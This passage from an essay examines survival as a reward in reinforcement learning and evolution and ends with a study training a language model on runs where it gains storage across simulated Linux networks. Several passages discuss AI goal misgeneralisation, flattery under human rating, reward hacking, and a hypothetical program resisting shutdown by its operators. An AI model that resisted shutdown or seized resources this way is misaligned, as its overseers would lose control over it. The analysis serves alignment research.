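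Removing the bonus does not always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, using a different training algorithm, and tested every policy without the bonus. The policies trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a clear margin. With no bonus, even a basic walking gait was too hard to find, and with a bonus of 5, training favored the bonus at the expense of the rest of the reward.

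Agents can also earn points for standing still when the penalty for it is too small. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition in controlling a simulated skeleton, and the early agents in one entry stood still for this reason. Their designers multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned slightly less than zero while moving at the right speed still earned 10.

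The survival bonus is still used. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on recorded human motion, gives a constant bonus at every step, partly to keep the total reward positive. If an agent loses 0.2 points per step in penalties and earns nothing, it loses 20 points by staying upright for 100 steps but only 0.2 by falling immediately. A bonus of 0.3 per step makes staying upright worthwhile.

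An agent rewarded for survival could collect reward forever by pausing the game, if the game allowed pausing and still counted paused steps. Schmidgall and Hays observed an endless Pong rally that had much the same effect without pausing.

### Rewarding the chance of survival

A point per step treats all living states alike, so an agent with a nearly flat battery earns as much as one in good condition. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward that distinguishes them. The derivation starts from the aim of maximising an agent's chance of staying alive for a given number of steps. Each state *sₜ* has some probability of surviving the next step. The chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of these probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. An agent can therefore accumulate the reward step by step:

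*rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1 | sₜ)*

The reward is 0 in a perfectly safe state, −0.01 where the chance of survival is 99 per cent, and −0.69 where it is 50 per cent.

Yoshida shows that the expected total of this reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the chance of survival, so maximising the reward does not always maximise that chance. Suppose policy A always gives a survival chance of 0.5, while policy B is equally likely to lead to a chance of 1 or a chance of 0.1. B's overall chance is 0.55, so an agent that only had to survive should choose B. But the average logarithm is −0.69 for A and −1.15 for B, so an agent maximising the reward would choose A. This is again the difference between arithmetic and geometric means, applied to chances of survival instead of growth.

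Yoshida tested the reward on a 3-by-3 grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent could move or eat, and did not know at first which was which. Its battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 from food. Eating poison halved its chance of surviving the next step. The battery's effect on survival followed the formula exp(−(*E* − 60)²/1000), where *E* is the charge from 0 to 100. The agent learned by SARSA, and its median lifetime grew well beyond that of an agent acting at random, which could not survive more than 25 steps. The trained agent kept its battery near 60, and the median amount of poison it ate was zero.

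The agent learned which object was food, but Yoshida defined what counted as a healthy battery level. Under the formula, even an agent with a full battery has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving each step. Taking the logarithm turns the formula into a penalty of (*E* − 60)²/1000, so the agent was in effect learning to keep its battery level, *E*, close to 60. Yoshida suggests that evolution might supply survival probabilities like these. For a machine, a designer would have to estimate them, and the reward would still be higher for idling than for work that shortened the machine's life.

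### Rewards for staying near a set point

Animals also have to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's "drive" as its distance from the ideal values, or set point:

*D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)*

Here *hᵢ* is the current level of variable *i*, *hᵢ\** is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive, *D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)*.

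Suppose the only variable is blood sugar, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so that the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal that raises blood sugar by 2 units gives a reward of 36 to an animal 10 units below its set point (100 − 64), 12 to an animal 4 units below (16 − 4), and −4 to an animal already at its set point. Food is therefore more rewarding when the animal is hungrier, and eating too much is punishing.

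Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if an animal discounts the future, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps its total discounted deviation from the set point as small as possible. In discrete steps, when the drive stays bounded, the total reward is

*D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)*

If *γ* is 1, the part in brackets no longer matters, and the total over a finite period is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that moved straight to its set point would earn the same total as one that nearly starved on the way. Discounting weakens an agent's incentive to live long under the survival reward, but the homeostatic reward needs it to keep an agent out of danger.

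The theory explains some behaviour that a simple response to need would not. Rats given alcohol after a distinctive cue gradually learn to raise their body temperature in advance, which offsets the cooling the alcohol causes. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, because preparing for the drop in temperature kept them closer to their set point overall.

Keramati and Gutkin also propose that an animal estimates a meal's benefit from taste and smell, because it cannot wait for digestion to find out how much the meal helped. These estimates can be wrong. Saccharin, for example, tastes as though it will meet a need but contains no calories. When the researchers added a fixed extra reward for very tasty food, their simulated agents kept eating past the set point. Reward matches bodily stability only while the estimates are unbiased.

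Later work, including *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, combines this kind of reward with neural networks. A designer could apply this reward to a machine by choosing set points for charge and temperature, but a machine at all its set points could earn no more reward. To get the machine to do tasks, the designer could add a variable that falls whenever it is idle, and would then have to decide how to weigh a shortage of work against a shortage of charge.

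### Surprise and the dark room

Keramati and Gutkin note that drive can also stand for surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. An animal is rarely found freezing or starving, so those states are surprising. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use surprise without set points. Their agent builds a statistical model of the states it has met so far in an episode and receives the reward

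*r(s) = log p(s)*

where *p(s)* is the probability the model gives to the new state. Familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of novelty search.

In Tetris, random pieces keep arriving, and the board fills with changing patterns unless the player clears rows. After training, the agent cleared rows almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. When controlling a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and, in the humanoid task, jumped off the cliff.

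Berseth and colleagues concede that in a static environment, their surprise-minimising agent may find a trivial solution, such as staying in a dark, empty room. They argue that the real world is unstable, so avoiding surprise takes effort. For example, a robot outdoors is exposed to changing weather and can make its surroundings more predictable by building a shelter. They measured instability by comparing how varied an agent's states are when it seeks novelty, avoids surprise or acts at random. Most of the Atari games they examined lacked the instability the method needs, and they expect it to do poorly on those games.

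This answer explains why the agent may have to learn something difficult, but the shelter it reaches is still a quiet room. In one of the researchers' tests, enemies chase the agent through a maze that has a safe room behind doors whose positions change. Under the best policy, the agent encounters more surprise while it looks for the doors and much less once it is inside. The agent needed an extra reward for exploration to find this policy, and it had no further task in the safe room.

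Another reply is that a dark room does not stay comfortable for an agent that gets hungry. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition, starvation is surprising however familiar the room is, because the set points stay the same. In SMiRL, the model learns from whatever the agent experiences, so a long period of hunger could itself become familiar. The reply also requires that the agent can observe its hunger. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that what an agent observes strongly influences what it does, and suggest that designers could specify tasks by choosing its observations. Both approaches put the designer's decisions back into the objective, as set points or as a list of sensors.

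Designers can add the surprise reward to an ordinary task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in a simulation of energy use and found by trial that a weight of about 0.12 on the surprise reward worked best. Energy use became steadier. The weight sets how much task reward is traded for lower surprise, and the researchers could tune it only because they had a separate measure of success.

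### Rewards for spreading genes

Survival is only part of evolutionary success, because an organism can also spread its genes through its offspring and relatives. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this into a reward. Each agent carries a genome, and at every step it earns

*rₜ = Σ k(gᵢ, gⱼ)*

where the sum runs over all agents alive at the next step, including itself, and *k* is the share of genes that agents *i* and *j* have in common. An identical copy adds 1 and an unrelated agent adds 0. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives who will live on, with later steps discounted. The algorithm estimates this sum from the relatives' own expected rewards, so it does not have to simulate their futures first.

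In the simpler of two grid worlds, five agents began with different genomes of one gene each. They gathered food, attacked neighbours and, with enough food, produced identical offspring. An agent could live for at most 50 steps and reproduce only between the ages of 5 and 40. Training passed through four stages:

1. Agents learned to survive and to attack any other agent they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce, but as families grew, their members often killed one another.
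3. They began to spare relatives, and average lifespan reached its peak.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on half of their stored food. Populations grew, while lifespans became shorter.

Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family to find out whether the cannibalism helped. That family became smaller over the long run. The reward for spreading genes favoured cannibalism, which a reward for an agent's own survival would have penalised.

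Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries many sets of network weights and concentrates on those that do well. Their method produced larger populations and longer lives. When they put the two best families from each method into the same world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. The comparison is not entirely fair, since CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that keep learning. They also had to use a small network, because CMA-ES becomes very slow with large ones.

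In the second world, pairs of agents produced offspring with a mixture of their 32 genes, so relatives could share anywhere from none to all of their genes. With training, the agents became better at preserving the original genes and seemed to find mates by gathering in one part of the map. They trained on a denser reward that counted the food their relatives collected instead of the number of relatives alive. In the simpler world, both rewards produced the same four stages, although progress was less steady when the reward counted living relatives.

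The genes in these experiments were labels that determined whose survival an agent earned points for. They did not determine behaviour, and they never mutated. Agents received each neighbour's degree of kinship as an input, so they did not have to learn to recognise relatives by appearance. The reward formula was fixed, but how much a policy could earn depended on the other families. In one run, families that had fallen behind caught up and disrupted the more successful ones.

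The discount also limits how far ahead success counts. In an example with *γ* = 0.9, a relative alive 50 steps (one full lifespan) after an agent's death adds about half a per cent as much as one alive immediately after it.

### Three ways to count success

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé doubt that Abrantes and colleagues clearly showed new social behaviour beyond teamwork. Rosseau and colleagues tested a related reward in a simpler setting, where 64 agents with different six-gene genomes played the prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus a fraction of its opponent's payoff, equal to the share of genes they had in common.

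Agents cooperated with an opponent when *c/b* was less than *h*, where *c* is what an agent gives up by cooperating, *b* is what the other player gains and *h* is now the share of genes in common. This matches Hamilton's rule, a biological principle about when organisms should help relatives. For example, if an agent gives up 1 to give the other player 3, it should cooperate with agents that share more than a third of its genes. Without the shared reward, all the agents defected. The agreement with biology is partly built in, because the rule follows from the reward formula, but the experiment shows that agents learning separately can find the predicted behaviour.

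Rosseau and colleagues proposed three rewards for evolutionary success in richer worlds but did not test them. The table compares the rewards over 100 steps for two genotypes, without discounting or partial relatives. One genotype begins with ten copies that all die after 20 steps, and the other has a single copy that survives all 100 steps.

| Reward | Ten copies, 20 steps | One copy, 100 steps |
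|---|---|---|
| Longevity: 1 per step while any copy is alive | 20 | 100 |
| Replication: 1 per birth, minus 1 per death | −10 | 0 |
| Combined: 1 per step for every living copy | 200 | 100 |

The combined reward, which Abrantes and colleagues used, favours the genotype that died out, while the other two favour the one that lasted. A designer has to choose between counts like these before "spread your genes" becomes an objective. Undiscounted replication has the same weakness as undiscounted drive reduction, because the total depends only on the number of copies at the start and the end.

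### Making the task a condition of survival

Designers can make an agent die unless it works, instead of adding a bonus for work. To stop the endless Pong rallies, Schmidgall and Hays added a rule that their self-copying networks would starve unless they scored at regular intervals. The networks then found a paddle position where the ball bounced off the side of the paddle, and from there they sometimes scored and never lost a point.

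The same change made networks fight in BattleZone, a tank game. Destroying tanks makes the game harder, so networks that only had to survive drove around avoiding the enemy. When they had to destroy tanks to eat, they destroyed a median of 102 over five lives. This was comparable to many of the best results from systems trained on the game's score, though several of those systems did better. The slowest experiment took about a day on a single processor core.

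Chance made survival a noisy test of the networks controlling a two-legged walker. The walker had to stay upright and move forward to gain energy, but its movements included random variation and each network had only one life, so good networks could die through bad luck. Whole populations sometimes collapsed. They became more stable when only 10 per cent of copies mutated and copies could appear anywhere in the row. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms often deal with the same problem by averaging several trials.

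The need to eat also determines how well a population learns the task. A simulated cheetah gained energy by running forward, and its speed became competitive with that of a cheetah trained by reinforcement learning. But once the cheetahs ran fast enough never to starve, they stopped dying. A network could copy itself only into an empty cell, so when the row was full, there was no room for a faster cheetah. The researchers would have had to make food scarcer to get more speed.

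## What evolved agents and humans pursue instead of fitness

In the reinforcement learning experiments, researchers chose what to reward, but animals inherit their rewards. Sugar tastes good and injuries hurt because ancestors that reacted this way left more offspring. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) calls the mechanism by which an animal judges how its actions affect its fitness a "motivation system", and argues that it has to evolve along with the behaviours it judges. Other researchers have let rewards evolve in simulated agents, which makes it possible to check whether selection for survival produces agents that pursue survival.

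### Inherited judgements of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They built a world of plants, carnivores, trees and walls, in which each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and the evaluation network used the same information to rate the agent's situation with a single number. The action network changed as the agent learned, but the evaluation network stayed the same for life.

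Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world. Their agents learn from the signal

*r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)*

where *x* is what the agent senses and *E* is the number from its evaluation network. If the number rises after an action, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same situation. If it falls, the agent becomes less likely to. An agent whose evaluation network gives high numbers near plants therefore learns to approach plants. If the network gives high numbers near carnivores, the agent learns to approach carnivores, and nothing it experiences can correct the network. Only selection can, by removing such agents before they have many offspring.

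Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo formally define each agent's objective as living as long as possible, but the learning rule never uses how long an agent lives. The agents learn to raise the evaluation network's output, which is a proxy for survival.

Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to last to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone. They published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each method. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents that used a short list of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table shows how many steps the populations lasted on average.

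| Method | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Random weights that never changed | 905 | not tried |

Neural networks with evolution alone did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Selection had little time to act in such short trials, but this cannot fully explain the result, because evolution alone also did worse than fixed random weights. Combining evolution with learning worked best for both kinds of agent. But replacing the networks with rules added about 200 steps, while adding evolution to networks that already learned added only about 60.

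Ackley and Littman also kept one successful population running far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. At first, agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Over many generations, selection favoured agents that approached plants from birth, and the learned behaviour became an instinct. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It can happen because learning takes time and involves mistakes, so an agent that behaves well at birth has an advantage.

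Once the agents had good instincts, selection no longer kept their evaluations accurate. Ackley and Littman called this "shielding". If agents flee from carnivores from birth, a mutation that makes the evaluation network give high numbers near carnivores does little harm, because agents seldom stay close enough to learn from it. Such mutations can accumulate without much effect on how long agents live. A later change, such as a weaker instinct or a new kind of carnivore, could then give agents time to learn from the wrong evaluations.

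Learning can also protect bad instincts. In the experiment by Griffioen and colleagues, agents that learned during their lives often survived by doing nothing, which saved energy, instead of learning which plants were edible. The researchers then weakened the poison so that populations could survive by evolution alone. Without learning, the agents became better at choosing edible plants and stored more energy, because those that chose badly died sooner. Griffioen and colleagues call this a "hiding effect" because learning kept poorly adapted agents alive, hiding their weaknesses from selection.

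### Evolved tastes for food, movement and poison

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let selection act on rewards more directly. Every agent began life with a random policy, so it inherited no instincts. What it inherited was two numbers, *w_food* and *w_act*, which set its reward at each step:

*r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|*

Here *n* is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and |*a*| is how hard it is driving its motors. The agents learned to accumulate this reward through reinforcement learning. Food gave them energy, while moving and staying alive used it up. Agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to have a child, which inherited slightly altered numbers. Unlike the agents in Griffioen and colleagues' experiment, these did not have to choose to reproduce, so they needed no reward for mating.

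The numbers started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After 300 to 400 generations, food rewards were positive in almost every agent in all five runs, and most were above 4. An engineer would probably have made the same choice. Kanagawa and Doya also expected a negative reward for movement, because movement wastes energy. That reward was slightly negative in three runs but large and positive in the other two.

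Under the formula, a positive reward for moving can far outweigh the reward for eating. The agents had to eat roughly once every 500 steps, which earned at most 10 points. With a movement weight of only 1, an agent driving both motors at full power would earn about 565 points over the same 500 steps. Agents like this earned nearly all their reward by moving, and could still live long enough to reproduce because they ran into food on the way. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which have not yet eaten anything and have no other reason to explore. Because the reward stays fixed for life, it also wastes energy in adults that already know how to find food.

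In another version, some of the food was poisonous and reduced the agents' energy. Rewards for eating poison still became positive in most runs, although rewards for normal food were larger. This may be because poison was less common than normal food. The world could hold 120 normal items, each providing 1 unit of energy, and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate both kinds in that ratio would still gain about 0.6 units per item, so it could survive without avoiding poison. By contrast, some populations evolved to dislike nutrient-poor food even though it gave them energy, perhaps because this made them look for better food.

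The agents' tastes also depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, the agents ate more than four times as much per step, and the food reward stayed close to zero. Almost any taste was good enough when food was everywhere. When the food was concentrated in one moving patch, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. A harsher world would not always have helped, since doubling the energy used by movement wiped out the population in all ten test runs.

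Kanagawa and Doya measured the evolved rewards, which show what learning reinforced but not exactly what each agent pursued. The reward formula had terms for food and movement, but none for staying alive or having offspring. Selection could therefore adjust only these proxies, and it did so reliably only for the one that mattered most.

### Rewards that parents revise

Inherited rewards can go out of date when the world changes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to make them change faster. The simulated creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world where they eat plants, processed food and other Ents. They can also groom one another or give each other coins and other items. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each part of its reward and an expectation of how much reward that part should bring over time. It then passes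 on to its own offspring versions of both that its experience has modified. A parent's experience can therefore change the next generation's rewards without waiting for a useful mutation, although biological genes do not normally work this way.

Bailey argues that a fixed reward limits adaptation because an agent that keeps learning only finds new ways to reach the same objective. Bailey instead defines success by implicit fitness. In the experiments, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged, increased a useful one, and responded appropriately to new objects in its world.

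The results show that inherited proxies can be corrected after the world changes, but not that the Ents came to value survival itself. Bailey wrote the initial parts of the reward, and revised weights can help only if a behaviour's effects show up in the Ents' experience or offspring in time. Bailey also acknowledges that selection may not find the best possible rewards, and that real animals are often stuck with inherited features that are far from ideal.

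### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the best-known example of evolved creatures whose goals differ from fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, uses this example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to argue that training may fail to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They describe how training could produce what they call a mesa-optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That goal may differ from the one training selected for.

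The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts help to relatives as well as offspring.
2. Humans did not come to pursue fitness. They want food, sex, status and other things that helped their ancestors pass on genes, and many use contraception.
3. The difference became large only after humans had changed their environment. Yudkowsky says that technology, including contraception, arrived in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection.
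4. Developers also train AI systems by favouring those that score well on some criterion.
5. An AI system may therefore pursue proxies for the criterion, and the difference may become clear only once the system is more capable or its circumstances have changed.

Nate Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky, adds that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do. When its abilities suddenly improve, its good behaviour may turn out to be "shallow". He calls this a "sharp left turn".

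If the first three steps are right, humans show that selection can produce intelligent creatures with goals of their own. That is enough to support the "may" in the conclusion. Yudkowsky goes further and expects such a failure by default. A single species cannot show how often this happens, so his claim depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

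Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness was never the target of natural selection. Suppose a breeder who likes light-coloured moths starts with a population of 100. Their colour depends on one gene, which has a light variant and a dark one. Thirty-six moths have two light variants, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder judges all of the first type light enough to breed, along with three quarters of the mixed moths and half of the dark ones. The light variant's share then rises from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells to the next generation, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one has a fitness of 32.5.

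The breeder wanted light moths. It would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to increase the moths' fitness, since the two numbers only measure how strongly the breeding favoured each variant. Sotala points out that the calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. Pale peppered moths were common in England until factories blackened some cities, which made dark moths harder for birds to see there. When the pollution cleared, pale moths became common again. "Selection for fitness" meant selection for dark wings while those cities were polluted and for pale wings after the pollution cleared.

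On this view, humans still pursue the things selection favoured in their ancestors. They want sex, but many also want children and care deeply about those they have. People controlled family size by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraceptives, so contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and offspring. According to anthropological work that Sotala cites, foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. If modern life resembles foraging more than farming, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested, people may be having fewer children for much the same reasons their ancestors did.

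Developers, by contrast, can keep selecting for the same thing. For example, a system that sorts pictures has to sort them correctly at every stage of training. Sotala therefore thinks human evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that AI systems will keep the goals they were selected for.

Sotala is right that fitness was not a fixed quantity that selection always raised, as the mathematics of natural selection also shows. But the argument from human evolution does not require fitness to be such a quantity. Genes always spread by leaving more copies than their rivals, while the traits that helped them do so changed. Humans acquired some of those traits, but not the goal of leaving more copies of their genes.

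The same thing can happen in AI training even when the selection criterion stays constant. If developers keep the answers people rate highly, they may select for accuracy when people can check the answer and flattery when they cannot. Sotala's picture-sorting example avoids this because the rule and the desired behaviour nearly coincide. Survival is at the other extreme, since the behaviour that keeps a system running depends on its surroundings. If inherited goals follow the traits that selection favoured, as Sotala argues, selecting for survival will produce different goals in different environments.

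The evidence about family size also doesn't solve the problem for a designer who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible. Even if people still follow the same evolved preferences, those preferences can lead them to have far fewer descendants than they could.

### Whether humans count as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that a score should measure the result, not people's reasons. By Cannell's estimate, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If training an AI system is like human evolution, and success means scoring high on the original criterion, then human evolution is one of the greatest successes in history.

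Cannell accepts that humans do not think mainly about spreading their genes, but suggests that a mind that did might have been a worse design. People have several overlapping motives that lead to children, and these can fail in many individuals without ruining the species. A few people do consciously try to have many descendants, and their genes would become more common if the other motives failed too often. Cannell also notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, so contraception did not arrive all at once. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of earlier civilisations that died out this way, and nobody has found any. But this is weak evidence, because perhaps no earlier species became intelligent enough to leave such traces.

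The commenter TekhneMakre replies that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, which can differ from increasing their total number of copies. A gene whose carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours will spread even if each copy slightly harms everyone, as defection did in the prisoner's dilemma. It will keep spreading even if this drives the species to extinction.

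Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that destroys its population will eventually destroy itself. TekhneMakre thinks selection within populations is far stronger, and objects that if any extreme outcome of a search can count as its target, no search can produce the wrong thing. The two measures are closer when a population has plenty of room to grow, but only until it fills the available space.

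How successful humans are therefore depends on the measure. Their numbers have grown enormously, but individuals often choose to have fewer children than they could raise. According to another comment on Cannell's essay, the worldwide average is 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 needed for a stable population, and many richer countries are below that level. Families that want more children may become more common over time, but whether selection corrects the trend toward fewer children depends on whether it works faster than culture and technology change people's lives.

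Cannell's evidence is about results, while the argument from human evolution is mainly about motives, so both can be right. A system may score well for a long time while pursuing something other than the score. Its past score is then good evidence of how it performs in the conditions where it earned that score, but weaker evidence of how it will perform in new ones.

The success looks even greater if one counts anything that lasts, including ideas, institutions and perhaps descendants that no longer use DNA. Humans might spread beyond Earth and survive for an extremely long time, but survival need not be their main goal, because staying alive is useful for almost any long-term aim, from raising children to finishing a cathedral. For the same reason, an AI system that was very good at surviving would not necessarily do what its developers wanted.

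### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection shaped how the human brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it did not directly teach anyone how to behave. People acquire most of their knowledge and many of their goals by learning during their lives. AI training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, based on what the network has just done. On this view, AI training is more like a person's upbringing than like the evolution of the species.

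In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, evolution set each agent's rewards, and the agent then learned from them. The agents that liked poison had learned correctly from rewards that encouraged the wrong thing. Selection could correct those rewards only through births and deaths. A developer who saw an agent eating poison, by contrast, could penalize it and continue training.

Human contraception also fits this account. Sex was rewarding before people could reliably separate it from having children, and natural selection could not revise the reward once they learned how. A developer who can observe a similar problem in an AI system and update the system in time is much better placed to correct it.

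Direct training still does not determine which goal a system learns. Suppose an agent learns to leave mazes whose exits are always green. It may have learned to look for exits or for green objects, and both earn the same reward. Training can separate the two only if some maze has an exit of another colour or a green object elsewhere. More frequent updates do not help if every example has the same ambiguity. Developers' rewards are also proxies, which makes reward hacking possible.

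Pope's objection weakens the comparison between natural selection and gradient training, but it applies much less to systems selected only for survival. If designers let programs run, remove those that fail and copy the rest, they give up the direct correction Pope has in mind. The programs may learn during their lives, but selection acts on what they inherit, as it did in humans and in Ackley and Littman's agents.

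### Dogs as a comparison

Some critics of the argument think AI training is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Breeders wanted animals that lived well with people, and over thousands of years they largely got them. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. They also respond to human faces with a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do so more often were bred for aggression.

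Breeders selected dogs for particular behaviour, so the fair test is whether dogs behave as their breeders hoped, not whether they try to maximise their genetic fitness. By that test, dogs are fairly reassuring. Sotala makes a similar point about moths, but dogs have complicated behaviour and a long history of living with humans.

AI developers also have two advantages over dog breeders. Gradient training does not have to wait for useful mutations the way breeding does. A language model can also represent an idea such as "what the user would want on reflection", whereas a dog's genome contains no concept of a good companion. Training can then connect that idea to behaviour, at least in the situations it covers. But a model may understand what people want without acting on it, just as people can understand genetic fitness without making it their goal.

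The comparison with dogs also leaves out the capability that made the human case worrying. Dogs never became capable enough to take over their own breeding or redesign their surroundings. A dog that likes its owner is safe partly because it has few ways to change the owner. A far more intelligent creature with a dog's desires might look after people, or it might prefer to create new owners who gave it more attention. The friendliness of ordinary dogs doesn't show which it would do, because breeders never had to select among dogs with such choices.

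The comparison between wolves and dogs mostly supports having people select AI systems for their behaviour, rather than training them only to survive. Both animals have to survive, but people chose which dogs to breed by how the dogs behaved towards them. If people had left the animals alone and kept whatever survived, they would have had no reason to expect a good companion.

### What survival leaves open

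The best-supported claim in the argument from human evolution is that people do not generally have genetic fitness as their goal. Sotala and Cannell explain human motives in different ways, but neither claims that they do. Natural selection aimed at fitness only in the sense that it applied a constant rule. The timing is less certain than Yudkowsky suggests, since people have limited the size of their families for thousands of years. How far the conclusion applies to an AI system depends mainly on how developers train the system, and it applies most directly to training that selects for survival alone.

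A system selected for survival won't necessarily abandon it as a proxy. People could not describe genetic fitness until recently, but a capable system might understand survival and value it for many reasons. Suppose a data centre deletes every program that stops responding. One program has learned to keep itself running, while another has learned to sort files and stays on because it still has files to sort. Both survive, and their survival records look the same. When the files run out, the second may shut itself down. If the operators decide to shut both down, the first may resist, but so may the second if it still has files to sort.

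Selection for survival therefore doesn't fully determine which goal a system learns. Different goals can keep a system alive in the same environment, and a system can keep a harmful goal as long as that goal doesn't affect whether it survives. The agents with a taste for poison survived because they gained enough from other food. In Ackley and Littman's long run, the evaluations could go wrong because good instincts protected the agents from the effects.

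Designers can narrow the range of goals by varying the conditions during selection, so that more of the wrong ones become fatal. Moving the food led Kanagawa and Doya's runs to the same result, a dislike of movement, whereas runs with evenly scattered food had split between two results. The method is limited to conditions that designers can simulate and errors that kill the system. Designers would have to look separately for goals that harm users without threatening the system's own survival.

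## Language models trained or tested on survival

Language models can read a description of their own situation, unlike the programs in Tierra and the networks that steered the robot swarms. Researchers can therefore study survival by telling a finished model that it faces shutdown and recording what it does, as well as by training a model on whatever persists. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) took the training approach in *Survival is the Only Reward*, and claim that survival in an environment can replace rewards, objective functions and outside judgements of quality.

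### Training on runs that gain storage

Dodgson and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a freely available language model with about 7 billion weights. They placed it in simulated networks of Linux computers, complete with files, passwords and permissions. The model could use one computer at the start and had to work out how to reach the others. It acted by writing code, which the system executed. Each run had five steps:

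1. The model wrote code to learn something new about its surroundings.
2. It listed strategies for gaining storage space.
3. It wrote code to carry out one of these strategies.
4. Whenever its code failed, it saw the error message and had up to three attempts to correct the code.
5. The system measured the change in usable space, *ΔR*.

The researchers kept only runs in which *ΔR* was above zero. Every prompt and response in those runs became a row of training data. Once they had 4,500 rows, they added 500 from a collection of programming questions and answers so that the model would not forget older skills. They then trained the model to reproduce the responses in the data, and the new version generated the next dataset.

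Training started from the original model each time, so behaviour could pass from one version to the next only through the data.

### Three ways to choose the data

The researchers ran three lineages, each to a thirteenth version. One trained on all of its earlier datasets, one on its latest three and one on its best three. The researchers also put every version through three tests of 100 runs each and kept these runs out of the training data. The table shows the average percentage of space freed in these tests, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

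| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 10 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 3.1 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 12.8 ± 2.8 | 17.1 ± 6.4 | 16.6 ± 0.9 |
| Latest three | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.8 ± 1.2 | 6.2 ± 2.0 | 8.8 ± 2.0 | 9.0 ± 1.9 |
| Best three | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 3.2 | 8.9 ± 1.2 | 11.6 ± 2.7 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |

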